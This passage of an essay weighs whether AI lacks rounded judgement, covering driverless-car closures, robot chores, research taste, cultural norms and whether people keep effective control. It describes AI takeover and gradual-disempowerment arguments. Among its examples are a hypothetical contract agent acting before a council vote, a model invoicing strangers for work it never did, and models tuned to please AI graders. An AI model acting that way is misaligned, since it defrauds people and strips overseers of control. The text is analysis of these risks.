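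One reading of the incidents is that the cars have poor judgement. A car that looks for a gap between patrol cars blocking a freeway has treated the police as an obstacle. A learner driver may never have seen a roadblock like this, but she can work out that the police want her to stop because she knows what they are for and much else about people.

The other reading is that the cars had too little training on closures. In that case Waymo can add examples to its simulator, and the fault will disappear as earlier ones did. Supporters of this view can fairly point out that human drivers, some of them drunk, also drive into roadworks. The crash statistics have a human baseline, but the reports on the closures contain no figure for how often human drivers make the same mistake.

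The two readings differ on how the cars will handle new surprises. If the cars only needed more examples, better training should gradually help them with situations that nobody included, such as a flooded underpass or a farmer waving traffic away from loose cattle. If they lack the understanding that the learner driver relies on, each new kind of surprise will catch them out until engineers account for it. A second nationwide pause and two recalls in a year slightly favour the second reading, but the evidence is thin because companies also issue recalls for ordinary software bugs.

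For passengers the answer may not matter much. A car that has 82% fewer injury crashes but occasionally makes a foolish mistake at a roadblock is still safer than the average driver, provided such mistakes stay rare and mild. The answer matters more for the scenario, because a machine that needs an engineer after every surprise can't manage a city's budget unsupervised.

### Housework

In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it is fairly easy to make computers match adults at intelligence tests and board games, but very hard to make them match a one-year-old at seeing and moving about. This is now known as Moravec's paradox. *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), from Physical Intelligence, a company that develops AI for robots, gives the example of the computer that beat the world chess champion but needed a person to move the pieces.

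The usual explanation is evolutionary, the same one Goldfeder and colleagues give for why walking feels easy and chess feels hard. Physical Intelligence adds that a language model could read everything on the internet and still not learn how to move an arm while scrubbing a greasy pan, because nobody writes it down, partly because everyone can already do it and partly because nobody knows how to put it into words.

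The company tested its robots on household tasks that Benjie Holson, who writes about robotics, had proposed as a "Robot Olympics". Each of the five events has a bronze, a silver and a gold task.

| Event | Gold-medal task | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Doors | Go through a self-closing door with a lever handle | Gold |
| Laundry | Turn a dress shirt the right way out and hang it up | Silver, for turning a sock inside out |
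| Tools | Use a key | Gold |
| Fingertips | Peel an orange | Silver, for picking up after a dog with a bag |
| Wet work | Clean a greasy pan | Gold |

The robot couldn't do the other two gold tasks because of its hardware. Its gripper was too wide for a shirt sleeve, and it could peel an orange only with a tool, which broke the rules.

The success rate averaged 52%, which is less impressive than the medals suggest. If a morning's housework took five such tasks, each with an independent 52% chance of success, all five would go right on about one morning in 26 (0.52⁵ ≈ 0.038). Most households would find that too unreliable. The company also collected new training data for each task, though usually less than nine hours of it.

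Another result from the same test is more encouraging. Physical Intelligence gave the same task-specific training to a standard model that handles pictures and text but had no earlier experience with robots. That model completed no tasks and got only 9% of the way on average, while the company's own model got 72% of the way. Practice at other physical jobs evidently carried over to keys and socks, so the shortage of data looks like a problem that money and time can reduce. The results are also a year old, and the company said it hadn't tried everything that might raise the success rate.

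Machines have caught up with people faster at understanding rooms than at cleaning them. Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2* tests whether a model can draw a flat's floor plan from about 20 photographs of the interior, across 50 flats. Scores run from 0 for random drawings to 1 for perfect ones. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 0.586, the same as the human result. That doesn't make it better at physical chores, but it removes one possible reason for a household robot to get lost.

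None of these tests includes much judgement, so a robot could win gold in every event and still clear a dining table badly. Suppose the table holds dirty plates, a half-finished jigsaw, a child's drawing and an unopened letter from the hospital. A competent cleaner would put the plates away, leave the jigsaw out instead of sweeping it into its box, and make sure that someone saw the letter. To do this, she has to guess what each thing means to people she may hardly know.

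### Testing with surprises

In shops, on roads and in homes, developers can fix the particular fault after each failure, but nobody can then easily tell whether the machine has better judgement or just one more memorised case.

Researchers could find out by keeping the surprises secret. People who know the trade would devise a hundred awkward events, such as a customer who offers $100 for a cheap drink, a policeman who waves traffic the wrong way up a street, or a jigsaw on a table that needs clearing. Machines and competent people would face these events during weeks of ordinary work, without knowing which were part of the test. Experienced shopkeepers, driving examiners and cleaners would judge how sensibly each participant reacted. The judges shouldn't know whether they are assessing a person or a machine, which is easy to arrange if they are reading a shop's accounts but difficult if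 they can see a robot's arm.

The decisive test would be to try the machine on a second list of events. Suppose people handle 90 of the first hundred events well and a machine handles 60. Its developers study the failures and retrain it, and it now gets 95 of the same hundred right. If it then handles 61 of a hundred *new* events well, it has learnt only the first list, and the scenario's claim holds for that kind of work even though the product has improved. If it handles 88 or 90, it has learnt something more general, which is strong evidence against the claim.

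## Taste, culture and deciding what is worth doing

Suppose a former mining town wants to mark the centenary of a pit disaster. A model could collect the names of the dead and write an accurate speech within minutes. Somebody still has to know that the colliery band must play, even if it plays badly, because the dead men's grandchildren are in it. Somebody also has to notice that the speech is lifeless, and decide whether the town should pay for a ceremony while the school roof leaks.

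Cultural judgement includes knowing what a work or custom means to a group, telling good work from merely correct work, and choosing what deserves effort. None of these has an agreed score, but researchers can compare a machine's judgements with those of people who know the field, or ask people to judge work without telling them who made it.

### Auden's course

In 1941 the poet W. H. Auden taught a literature course at the University of Michigan that required students to read 6,000 pages and memorise long poems. A committee of his students called the final exam "impossible and inhumane". Mollick asked Claude Fable 5.2 to recreate the course in a fun way that taught people about poetry instead of punishing them.

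Fable built a website covering the 35 major works on Auden's list, what he wrote on the blackboard and the records he played. It annotated the poems with comments from his published scholarship. Some of its agents criticised every word, and others checked the claims against the sources. Mollick thinks the work would have taken people months. He checked it himself and with other AI systems, and found no major errors.

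The first version was an accurate but joyless fifteen-week course with tests. When Mollick complained and asked for something beautiful, Fable produced a children's game about ringing bells. Later it explained the rhythm and word choice of poems with great confidence, but didn't consider what Auden had said about them. Fable corrected each fault in minutes, but hadn't noticed any of them itself.

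Mollick wonders whether this was a difference in taste, his own failure to say what he wanted, or a weakness in the AI. The answer differs from fault to fault. He had asked for fun, so the dull first version did not meet a clear request. "Beautiful" was vaguer, and someone else might have liked the bells. He may never have asked explicitly for Auden's views on rhythm, but a good teaching assistant would realise that people take Auden's course to learn what Auden thought.

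Fable evidently had the skill to make a better site. A useful test would be to show it the dull version in a new session and ask whether a curious adult would enjoy it. If it answered no, its taste would be adequate and the problem would be how it checks its own work. Human web designers should get the same brief, since clients often reject their first versions too.

An unclear request is only a partial excuse, because a good colleague works out what people mean. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that OpenAI's newest model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to tell what the user wanted. He finds it very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly. His evidence is mostly users' reactions, but we would expect this pattern if training with AI graders teaches a model the graders' taste. 凤凰网 similarly describes Fable 5.2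 as able to finish a very complicated task but unable to judge when to stop, as with its 87,000-word rulebook.

### Choosing between research proposals

Scientists also have to decide what is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers on each question. They discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test keeps only pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart and felt strongly confident about. That left 92 pairs, drawn from 50 proposals.

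To estimate human performance, the team compared these verdicts with scores from researchers who hadn't taken part in the same discussion. Those scores matched the verdicts 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched them 60% of the time, and the worst 41%. Guessing would match them 50% of the time.

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general agent tests. Skill at carrying out tasks evidently doesn't guarantee this kind of taste.

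The test has only 92 pairs, though, so the margin of error on each model's score is about ten percentage points either way. If all 19 models had guessed at random, there would have been about an even chance of at least one reaching 60%. The worst model's 41% could also be due to chance. Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it had more time to think, which is some evidence that it did better than guessing.

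Baig and colleagues also found two biases in the models' answers. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question behind it, despite instructions to avoid this. When the team removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question.

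On the other 74 pairs, Fable 5 scored 69%, while people agreed about 79% of the time on a larger set of such pairs. Much of the model's shortfall may therefore come from one correctable habit. The remaining ten-point gap is noticeable, but the test is too small to establish it firmly.

### Whether experts are the right standard

Before their discussions, the researchers in TASTE agreed 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. The 77% figure applies to pairs chosen because someone had a strong opinion about them. Some disagreements were mundane, and in 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal. In another 21%, the researchers valued or combined importance, novelty and practicality differently. Disputes like these make rounded judgement hard, and filtering for agreement probably removes many of them.

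In the online discussion of *TASTE*, a commenter objected that people had discussed their verdicts while the models had not. One of the study's authors agreed that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another commenter calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal.

Expert opinion can also change once somebody does the research. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers each spent more than 100 hours carrying out an idea written by either an expert or a language model. Reviewers then judged the results without knowing where the ideas had come from. The AI's ideas had been rated higher as proposals, but their scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas after the work was done, and the human ideas came out ahead on many measures. People had overrated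 the AI's proposals, so a machine that copied their first judgements would have made the same mistake.

Judging by results avoids this problem where results exist. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research and let them decide which experiments to run. A separate coding agent carried out the experiments, so a model couldn't win by being a better programmer. The study measured how much computing power each model or person needed to reach a given score. Sherburn recruited 24 experts and compared the models with the best human attempt at each problem. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

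Models may already be better than experts at choosing the next experiment, while they trail experts at choosing between whole projects. Only the first task gives quick feedback. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and TasteVal had as few as two experts on a problem. Sherburn also counts picking interesting problems as part of research taste, which the test doesn't measure because it supplies the problem.

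Citations are another possible standard. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste*, a forum post from 2025, uses citation velocity:

V(t) = dC/dt

Citation velocity is the rate at which a paper gains citations. A paper that goes from 10 citations to 40 in six months has an average velocity of five a month. Measuring this requires no panel of experts, but papers on fashionable subjects collect citations quickly whether or not they are good, so a model trained on this measure could learn to recognise fashionable papers instead of good ones.

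A larger test would at least reduce the role of luck. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) have assembled 1,099 real research proposals, with expert judgements on 327 of them, to test whether models can recognise a sound method before anyone spends money on it. But soundness is closer to correctness than to taste, because a sound experiment may still not be worth doing.

None of these tests compares machines with a merely competent person. Most adults would probably do no better than chance on TASTE, because they couldn't understand the proposals. TASTE is therefore evidence that models do worse than specialists, which is a weaker claim than the scenario's.

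### Work that readers prefer

The ability to make something people like is different from the ability to recognise good work. A songwriter can write a hit without knowing which of her songs it will be, and a good editor may be unable to write a novel.

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) tested the first ability in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*. Writers with postgraduate training and three AI systems wrote passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors. Then 159 expert and ordinary readers compared the passages without knowing who had written them.

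When the AI systems were given only instructions and examples, experts strongly preferred the human writing. Their odds ratio for quality was 0.13, where 1 means no preference and values below 1 mean they preferred the human writing. Ordinary readers were divided. After the researchers trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI writing, with odds ratios of 1.87 for quality and 8.16 for faithfulness to the author's style.

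That is impressive, but imitating an author takes much less taste, because the author has already spent decades deciding what to write about and what to leave out. A short passage also doesn't show whether a model could sustain that quality for a whole book. Still, the study shows that experts can't always tell human prose from a machine's.

Haverals and Martin (2025), in *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI*, showed 556 people and 13 AI models passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau and versions by GPT-4. Some passages had no label, some had a true one and some a false one. Labels shifted preferences towards supposedly human work by 13.7 percentage points among people and 34.3 points among the AI models.

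An AI critic that is influenced so strongly by the name on a piece is a poor judge of the writing, though people clearly have the same fault. These models are now old, and newer ones may be less influenced by labels. To find out, developers have to test judging separately from writing, because good prose from a model is no evidence that it can edit.

### Customs that outsiders miss

If a taxi driver in Tehran waves away a passenger's money, he usually expects the passenger to insist. This is *taarof*, an Iranian system of ritual politeness. *We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr et al., 2025) presents 450 role-play scenarios about taarof that native Persian speakers checked. In situations that called for taarof, five leading models behaved correctly about 34% to 42% of the time, compared with 82% for native speakers.

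The models' replies were often polite by the usual Western measures but still wrong. In this they resembled well-meaning foreigners, since people who weren't Iranian did no better, scoring 42%. People who had grown up with Persian as a family language scored about 60%. Each group had only 11 people, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between native speakers and foreigners is too big to be explained by chance alone.

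A broader test, *NormAd* (Rao and colleagues, 2025), asked models to judge whether behaviour was socially acceptable in about 2,600 everyday situations from 75 countries. Even when the researchers supplied the relevant custom, the best models scored below 82%, while people scored above 95%. The models also adapted better to English-speaking cultures than to those of poorer countries.

The two results point to different weaknesses. One is a lack of information about taarof, which training can supply. The other is difficulty working out what a rule means in a particular case, which shows when a model misapplies a rule it has just been given. Newer models have long since replaced those used in both studies, so the size of either weakness today is unknown.

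### A skill or a form of membership

Long before anyone could try to teach taste to a machine, philosophers argued about whether it could be passed on. In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), David Hume held that the true standard is the joint verdict of critics who have practice, make comparisons and free themselves of prejudice. On that view, their verdicts are something like data that a machine could learn from.

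Several experiments support this. After Gohari Sadr and colleagues trained one model on preferred and rejected replies, its score for taarof rose from 37% to almost 80%, close to the native speakers' level. Tong and colleagues (2026), in *AI can learn scientific taste*, trained a model on 700,000 pairs of papers, one heavily cited and one rarely cited in each pair. It predicted impact better than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, even in fields it hadn't trained on.

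When Baig and colleagues showed models examples of the researchers' preferences in TASTE, the models often picked up crude rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. A machine can predict many verdicts this way without understanding the reasons for them, but it will go wrong when someone proposes a new technique.

Richard Wollheim's *Art and Its Objects* describes the opposing principle, that people must judge a work's aesthetic value from their own experience of it and can hardly pass that judgement on to anyone else. Something similar seems true of customs. A model might correctly predict that the mining town would want its band to play, but the ceremony belongs to the town partly because the townspeople chose it. They may also change their minds while arguing about it, and a model trained on earlier ceremonies would miss the change.

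As with immigration policy, this argument is stronger on who should decide than on who judges well. People already let editors, museum curators and wedding planners make choices of taste for them, and immigrants learn customs they didn't grow up with. Belonging to a culture may simply be the usual way to get enough practice at judging its customs and tastes.

Researchers could test this by training a model on a community's verdicts up to a certain date, then asking it about later works and disputes. They should compare its answers with those of community members and of outsiders who have lived there for years. If the model predicted members' new verdicts as well as other members did, taste would look like a learnable skill. If the long-term residents could do this but the model couldn't, the model would more likely be lacking experience of living there. If only people born into the community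 could do it, there would be a much stronger case that taste depends on membership.

In TASTE, talking to a colleague helped researchers reach verdicts that people outside the conversation shared, at least when the researchers felt confident. A harder test for a model would be to have half of the researchers discuss the proposals with it instead. If their revised verdicts matched those of outside colleagues as often as the other half's did, and the projects they favoured later turned out well, the model would be contributing to the community's taste as well as copying it.

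## Feeling in control and being in control

The scenario's fourth claim is only that people feel in control. People have effective control if they can understand, refuse and reverse what machines do without consequences they can't bear. A child in the back seat with a toy steering wheel may feel very much in control of the car but has no effective control over it.

### Why people would feel in control

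People in the scenario would have decent reasons to feel in control. They would set the goals, since somebody has to tell a machine what the city or company wants. They would choose between the options it offered, and the law would give them the final say. They would also find it hard to feel ruled by machines that do foolish things, such as writing an 87,000-word rulebook.

All of this is evidence of some control, but people can also feel in control when they aren't. In 1975 the psychologist Ellen Langer described an experiment in which office workers bought lottery tickets for a dollar. Some chose their own ticket and others were given one. When asked later what they would sell it for, those who had chosen wanted $8.67 on average, and the others $1.96. Choosing a ticket doesn't improve its chance of winning. Langer called this the illusion of control.

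A council that picks one of three budgets does affect the result, unlike the office workers. But choosing would probably make councillors feel in control whether their effect was large or small.

Chess players once had a large share in the decisions they made with computers, but later lost most of it. In 1998 Garry Kasparov played a match in which both sides could consult a computer. In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won a chess website's tournament open to any mixture of people and programs, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov later wrote that teams of people and machines had beaten even the strongest computers playing alone. The people helped because they knew when to distrust the programs, even though the programs calculated better.

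Since 2005, chess engines have become so strong that a person who overrules Stockfish nearly always chooses a worse move, except in a few positions such as fortresses. A player could still read the engine's suggestions and approve each one, and doing so might feel much as it did then.

### What effective control requires

People have effective control over a decision if they meet four conditions:

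1. They know that a decision is being made.
2. They can assess it well enough to tell a good one from a bad one.
3. They can refuse it at a cost they can bear.
4. Their refusal takes effect.

A person who fails to meet any one of these conditions loses control. Someone who accepts a 40-page phone contract because she needs the phone for work knows that she is agreeing to something, but she can't realistically assess it or refuse it.

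The first condition matters because people can miss a decision that a machine has made for them. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, says that a person must be able to tell which decisions are theirs, "however confidently the AI offers to make them".

### A city budget

Suppose a city has to save £12 million. An AI system forecasts tax receipts, works out the options and drafts the documents, and the council picks one of three budgets. The first closes four libraries, the second cuts evening buses and the third lays off the park gardeners. After a public debate that lasts until midnight, the bus cuts win by two votes. Everyone there believes the council decided the budget, but it only chose among the options the AI system had worked out.

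All three budgets also close the swimming pool, because the system found early on that this was the cheapest saving. Nobody debated the closure, and the council failed to meet the first condition without noticing.

The second condition is also hard to meet. All three budgets rely on a forecast that tax receipts will grow by 3%. On receipts of £200 million, each percentage point of growth is worth £2 million, a sixth of the saving. Councillors can ask the system to justify its forecast, and it will do so fluently. But *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes an experiment in which an AI's explanations made people more likely to accept its recommendations, whether those were right or wrong.

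If the council rejected all three options, it would probably miss the legal deadline, which is nine days away. The finance office once had twelve people who could write a budget and now has two.

Now suppose a councillor spots the pool and the council votes to save it. A software agent that manages the city's contracts has already cancelled the pool's maintenance and moved the lifeguards to other jobs. The vote is legally valid, but the pool still shuts in April.

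A rough calculation shows how little of the choosing the council did. If the budget covers ten services and each could have five levels of funding, there are 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, possible budgets. Information theory measures a choice between n equally likely options in bits:

bits = log₂(n)

Picking one budget out of all the possible ones takes 23.2 bits of information, and picking one out of three takes 1.6, so the council's vote supplied about 7% of the information needed. This figure is crude because most of the possible budgets are absurd, such as those that leave the city without a fire service, and anyone would reject them. It also leaves out the goals that the council set. People get more control by setting limits early than by choosing at the end. If councillors had fixed the funding of two services before the search began, they would have supplied another 4.6 bits, nearly three times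 as much as their final vote.

Councils already choose between options that officials draft, and officials leave things out too. Relying on an AI system is different partly because a councillor can ring the official who wrote a draft, and the opposition can get its figures from somebody else. If both parties consult the same AI system, they get the same omissions. The council could reduce that risk cheaply by asking a second system, from another developer, to list everything the three budgets have in common.

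### Losing the skill to take over

The council's difficulty in refusing resembles a problem described by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial automation. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she argued that designers automate whatever they can and leave people to take over when the machine fails. People need practice to do that well, but automation deprives them of it. They also have to watch for faults in something that rarely goes wrong, which people do badly.

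The loss can begin before the machine can do the work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and workers stop investing in the skills for a job because they expect AI to take it over. A city might stop training finance staff years before it has a system that can replace them.

One reply is that organisations can pay to maintain skills. Airlines send pilots to simulators to practise engine failures that most of them will never meet, and a council could have its staff write every third budget without the system. That would work, though a council looking for £12 million would be tempted to cut the exercise. Some skills can also be lost safely. Hardly any treasurer adds up columns by hand now, and cities haven't lost control of their budgets as a result. The skill worth protecting is knowing the city well enough to notice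 what a budget leaves out, which would have caught the problem with the swimming pool.

### Following the machine's advice

People who still have their skills may defer to a machine anyway. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. The questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an Italian cartoon, and participants could always decline to answer. Some could consult a language model, which the researchers had picked because it got nearly all these details wrong.

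In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time when they could ask it. In another, access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10% and raised the average confidence rating from about 30 to 76.

Financial incentives helped only partly. In one experiment, a right answer earned ten cents, a wrong one cost ten cents, and a reminder appeared before every question. People with AI then asked for its advice less often and were right 16% of the time instead of 11%. But they declined to answer 8% of the questions, while people without AI declined 41%.

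Film trivia is very different from public finance, and ten cents is a small stake. Leading models also got many of the questions right, so the experiments don't show how often AI misleads people in practice. But they are relevant to the second condition, because a council sometimes needs to be able to say it doesn't know whether a forecast is right.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports nearly the opposite pattern. Its participants rejected correct advice from an AI more often than they followed incorrect advice. Members of the public followed incorrect advice in 9% of trials, and cadets at West Point, the American military academy, did so in 3.9%.

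The two findings may be compatible. Hardly anyone remembers the colour of the turtle, so participants had no answer of their own to compare with the machine's, whereas people with training or a firm view do. But expertise protects people only partly. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with what they thought was an AI system. When its suggestions were wrong, their accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45%, and experience reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it. In another study they cite, recruiters with a good AI system read applications less carefully and made worse choices than recruiters with a deliberately flawed one.

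People may leave a machine's mistake in place, even when they know about it, if correcting it is a nuisance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's labels and were less likely to fix its mistakes when doing so took extra effort. The same may happen with a budget that would take a great deal of effort to rewrite in nine days.

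Resisting advice isn't a virtue in itself, though. A council that threw out every third recommendation at random would look independent and govern badly.

### Whether adding a person improves the decision

If people follow some bad advice and reject some good advice, their presence might not improve decisions at all. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments, most of them with older kinds of AI. They expressed each difference as Hedges' g:

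g = k · (M₁ − M₂) / s

M₁ and M₂ are the average scores of the two groups, s is the standard deviation of scores within the groups, and k is a small correction for experiments with few participants. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example in which the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%.

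According to Margondai and colleagues, people and AI together did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). This is encouraging for the scenario, in which people are better at rounded judgement. *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that the losses came in tasks that involved making decisions, and that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no clear overall loss.

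In *AutoAnalysis*, the same researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the exercise for generative AI, which produces text and images. They used AI agents to find and read the studies, and by late October the agents had covered 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 70% of people without it. But the combination again did worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone (g = −0.35).

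The hopeful part of the 2024 result looks weaker in the new data. AI helped people a lot when it was the stronger partner, but not when they were. Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, which suggests that the system should forecast the tax receipts while the council decides how much a swimming pool is worth. Vaccaro and colleagues warn, though, that such patterns don't prove cause and effect. They also checked only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work, so some errors may remain.

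A person can correct a machine only if the two make different mistakes. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) treats this mathematically. As a simple illustration, suppose the machine is wrong in 10% of cases and the person in 30%. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are wrong in only 3% of cases, so someone who always chose the right answer when either gave it would be right 97% of the time. If the person is also wrong whenever the machine is, even perfect choices would be right only 90% of the time, the same as the machine alone. Councillors who learn about the city mainly from the system's summaries will tend to share its mistakes.

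All these experiments measure how good the decisions are, and people may reasonably want control even where they decide somewhat worse. Voters don't give up elections because experts might choose better. But if people make the machine's decisions worse on average, somebody will propose taking control away from them.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of society without any machine seizing it. They think institutions serve people partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions depend on people. A state, for example, can't run without taxpayers, soldiers and clerks. If AI does the work, institutions will depend on people less, and votes and purchases will also lose much of their force. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue, which depend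 less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them.

A city council keeps the buses running partly because residents need them to get to work, and taxes on their wages help fund its budget. If most of its revenue came from a data centre, the council would have more reason to worry about the centre's electricity supply than about the evening buses. Residents could still vote, but the data centre's owner could spend its profits to influence them. Politicians would still formally make the laws, but they would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and even what the existing law was.

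This argument depends on machines becoming more competitive than people at almost everything, including making decisions. In this scenario machines lack people's rounded judgement, but they can still be more competitive if they are cheaper. Kulveit and colleagues point out that people already use AI for stories and pictures, even though the best human artists could do better, because it costs little and adapts to each user. A city could likewise replace a good treasurer with a worse machine to save money, so better human judgement is weak protection by itself.

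Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts include only the feedback that makes things worse. People notice what is happening to them, organise and fight back, and he expects serious social conflict over AI long before people could quietly become powerless. There is already some evidence of this. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 57% of Americans opposed building a data centre in their community and only 14% were comfortable with one nearby.

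Jedlička's objection is convincing for changes that people can see. A data centre is a huge building that may push up electricity bills, while the decision to close the pool was a line in all three budgets. Resistance also depends on people feeling they have lost something. Councillors who feel in control have no reason to organise, so the feeling could weaken the resistance Jedlička is counting on.

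### The argument from Stockfish

People could also lose an open conflict with machines whose judgement was worse than theirs. The forum post *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* argues this using the example of Stockfish, which beats every human player despite its trouble with fortresses. The poster expects that an AI better than people at everything except one well-known set of puzzles would be "pretty capable of taking over the world".

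The basic point is sound, because a machine only has to be better at whatever decides the contest. Its weaknesses matter only if its opponent can steer the contest towards them. Even Magnus Carlsen can't reliably steer the chess engine Stockfish into a fortress, a kind of defensive position that engines can misjudge. If hacking and speed decided a conflict between people and machines, it wouldn't matter that the machines were bad at making speeches.

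But a struggle over a society differs from chess, where both players start with equal armies, have to obey the rules and may not switch each other off. People own the power stations and write the laws, so at present they have an enormous advantage and can change the rules halfway through. That advantage shrinks as people come to depend on the machines. Once an AI system runs a city's payments and hospital rotas, switching it off would also hurt whoever did it.

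Opponents can also look for a machine's weaknesses and exploit them repeatedly. In 2023 the American amateur Kellin Pelrine beat a leading Go program in 14 games out of 15, although the program was far stronger than any person in ordinary play. His victory is encouraging, but he relied on a trick that another program had discovered.

Fortresses are also rare in chess, whereas politics often calls for rounded judgement. A machine trying to gain power would have to win allies, keep secrets and guess how frightened people would react. One that invoiced strangers for work it hadn't done, as Qwen did when it ran a business, would soon attract attention. A machine would also need a reason to seek power, whereas Stockfish's developers built it to win.

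The comparison shows that better judgement doesn't guarantee control. It is much less useful for predicting who would win a conflict between people and machines, because that depends on how much people have handed over to the machines beforehand.

### Keeping machines specialised on purpose

Some writers want to limit what people hand over to machines by never building general ones. The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, defines AGI as a combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He thinks people can manage systems with one or two of these properties. A driverless taxi is autonomous and drives well but can't do anything else, and a chatbot that only answers questions is general and intelligent but takes no actions. In his view, the danger comes from combining all three at or above the level of the best people.

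Aguirre proposes four measures. Companies would have to measure and report the computing power they use. Governments would cap how much anyone could use to train an AI system or to run one. Developers who combined the three properties would be liable for any harm, even if they had been careful, while makers of more limited tools would get legal protection. Finally, the rules would become stricter as systems became riskier. He thinks governments could enforce all this because only a few companies make the specialised chips.

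AI has moved towards what he wanted to prevent. Claude Fable 5.2 directed more than a thousand agents for eight days and can also explain a poem, so the limits he wanted might now require companies to withdraw products that people already use. A cap on computing power would also restrict AI less over time, as better methods got more out of the same chips.

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, suggests that society could have a vast range of AI services instead of one general agent. Each service would have a limited task, and some would develop new services. A translation service might know a great deal about the world, but its job would end with the translation. Drexler thinks such services could together do everything people want from a general intelligence. He accepts that somebody could use them to build a dangerous agent, but by then everyone else would have powerful services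 for defence.

Under both proposals, the scenario's third claim would hold because people had decided not to build machines with general intelligence. The weak point is the coordinator, because a system that decides when to use each specialist tool and acts on the results for days has a good deal of autonomy and generality. Drexler's services would therefore protect human control only if people did the coordinating themselves, or at least supervised it closely.

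### Competitive pressure

Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to fall behind competitors that let AI decide. Similarly, a city whose council takes six weeks to approve a building contract might lose builders to a neighbouring city whose AI system approves one in a minute.

Drexler replies that this pressure is strong only where speed matters. Missile defence and financial trading leave no time for a person to think, so machines will make those decisions. Strategy is slower, and "if AI systems can make excellent decisions, then they can suggest excellent options". A leader therefore loses little by choosing among those options instead of letting the machine decide. He notes that American planners have revised their nuclear strategy over decades, even though it provides for a very fast response. He expects senior people to keep their authority because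 the risks of giving it up would grow and the benefits would shrink.

Drexler is probably right that leaders will keep their authority, but the council also kept its authority and still lost the pool. Choosing between excellent options gives people control only if they can see what the options leave out. Drexler partly anticipates this, as he wants advisers to show costs, benefits and risks that can't be reduced to one total, and not to design proposals to win acceptance. Such a list would probably have mentioned the pool. But he also concedes that competition may favour systems whose messages are appealing for the wrong reasons, and a busy council might well prefer a short, confidently worded document.

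Aguirre proposes dealing with competition by holding everyone to the same rules at once, since a company loses nothing by being careful if its rivals have to be equally careful. This is better in principle but much harder to achieve, because it needs agreement between countries that regard AI as a source of military power.

### The dispute of November 2026

In late November 2026, AI leaders argued publicly about handing decisions over to AI. Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems once this is safe. People who hold this view often argue that once driverless cars are demonstrably safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive much less. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive,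 had said in February that people would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI. He had also said that people should stay in charge in many cases, even if they make worse decisions.

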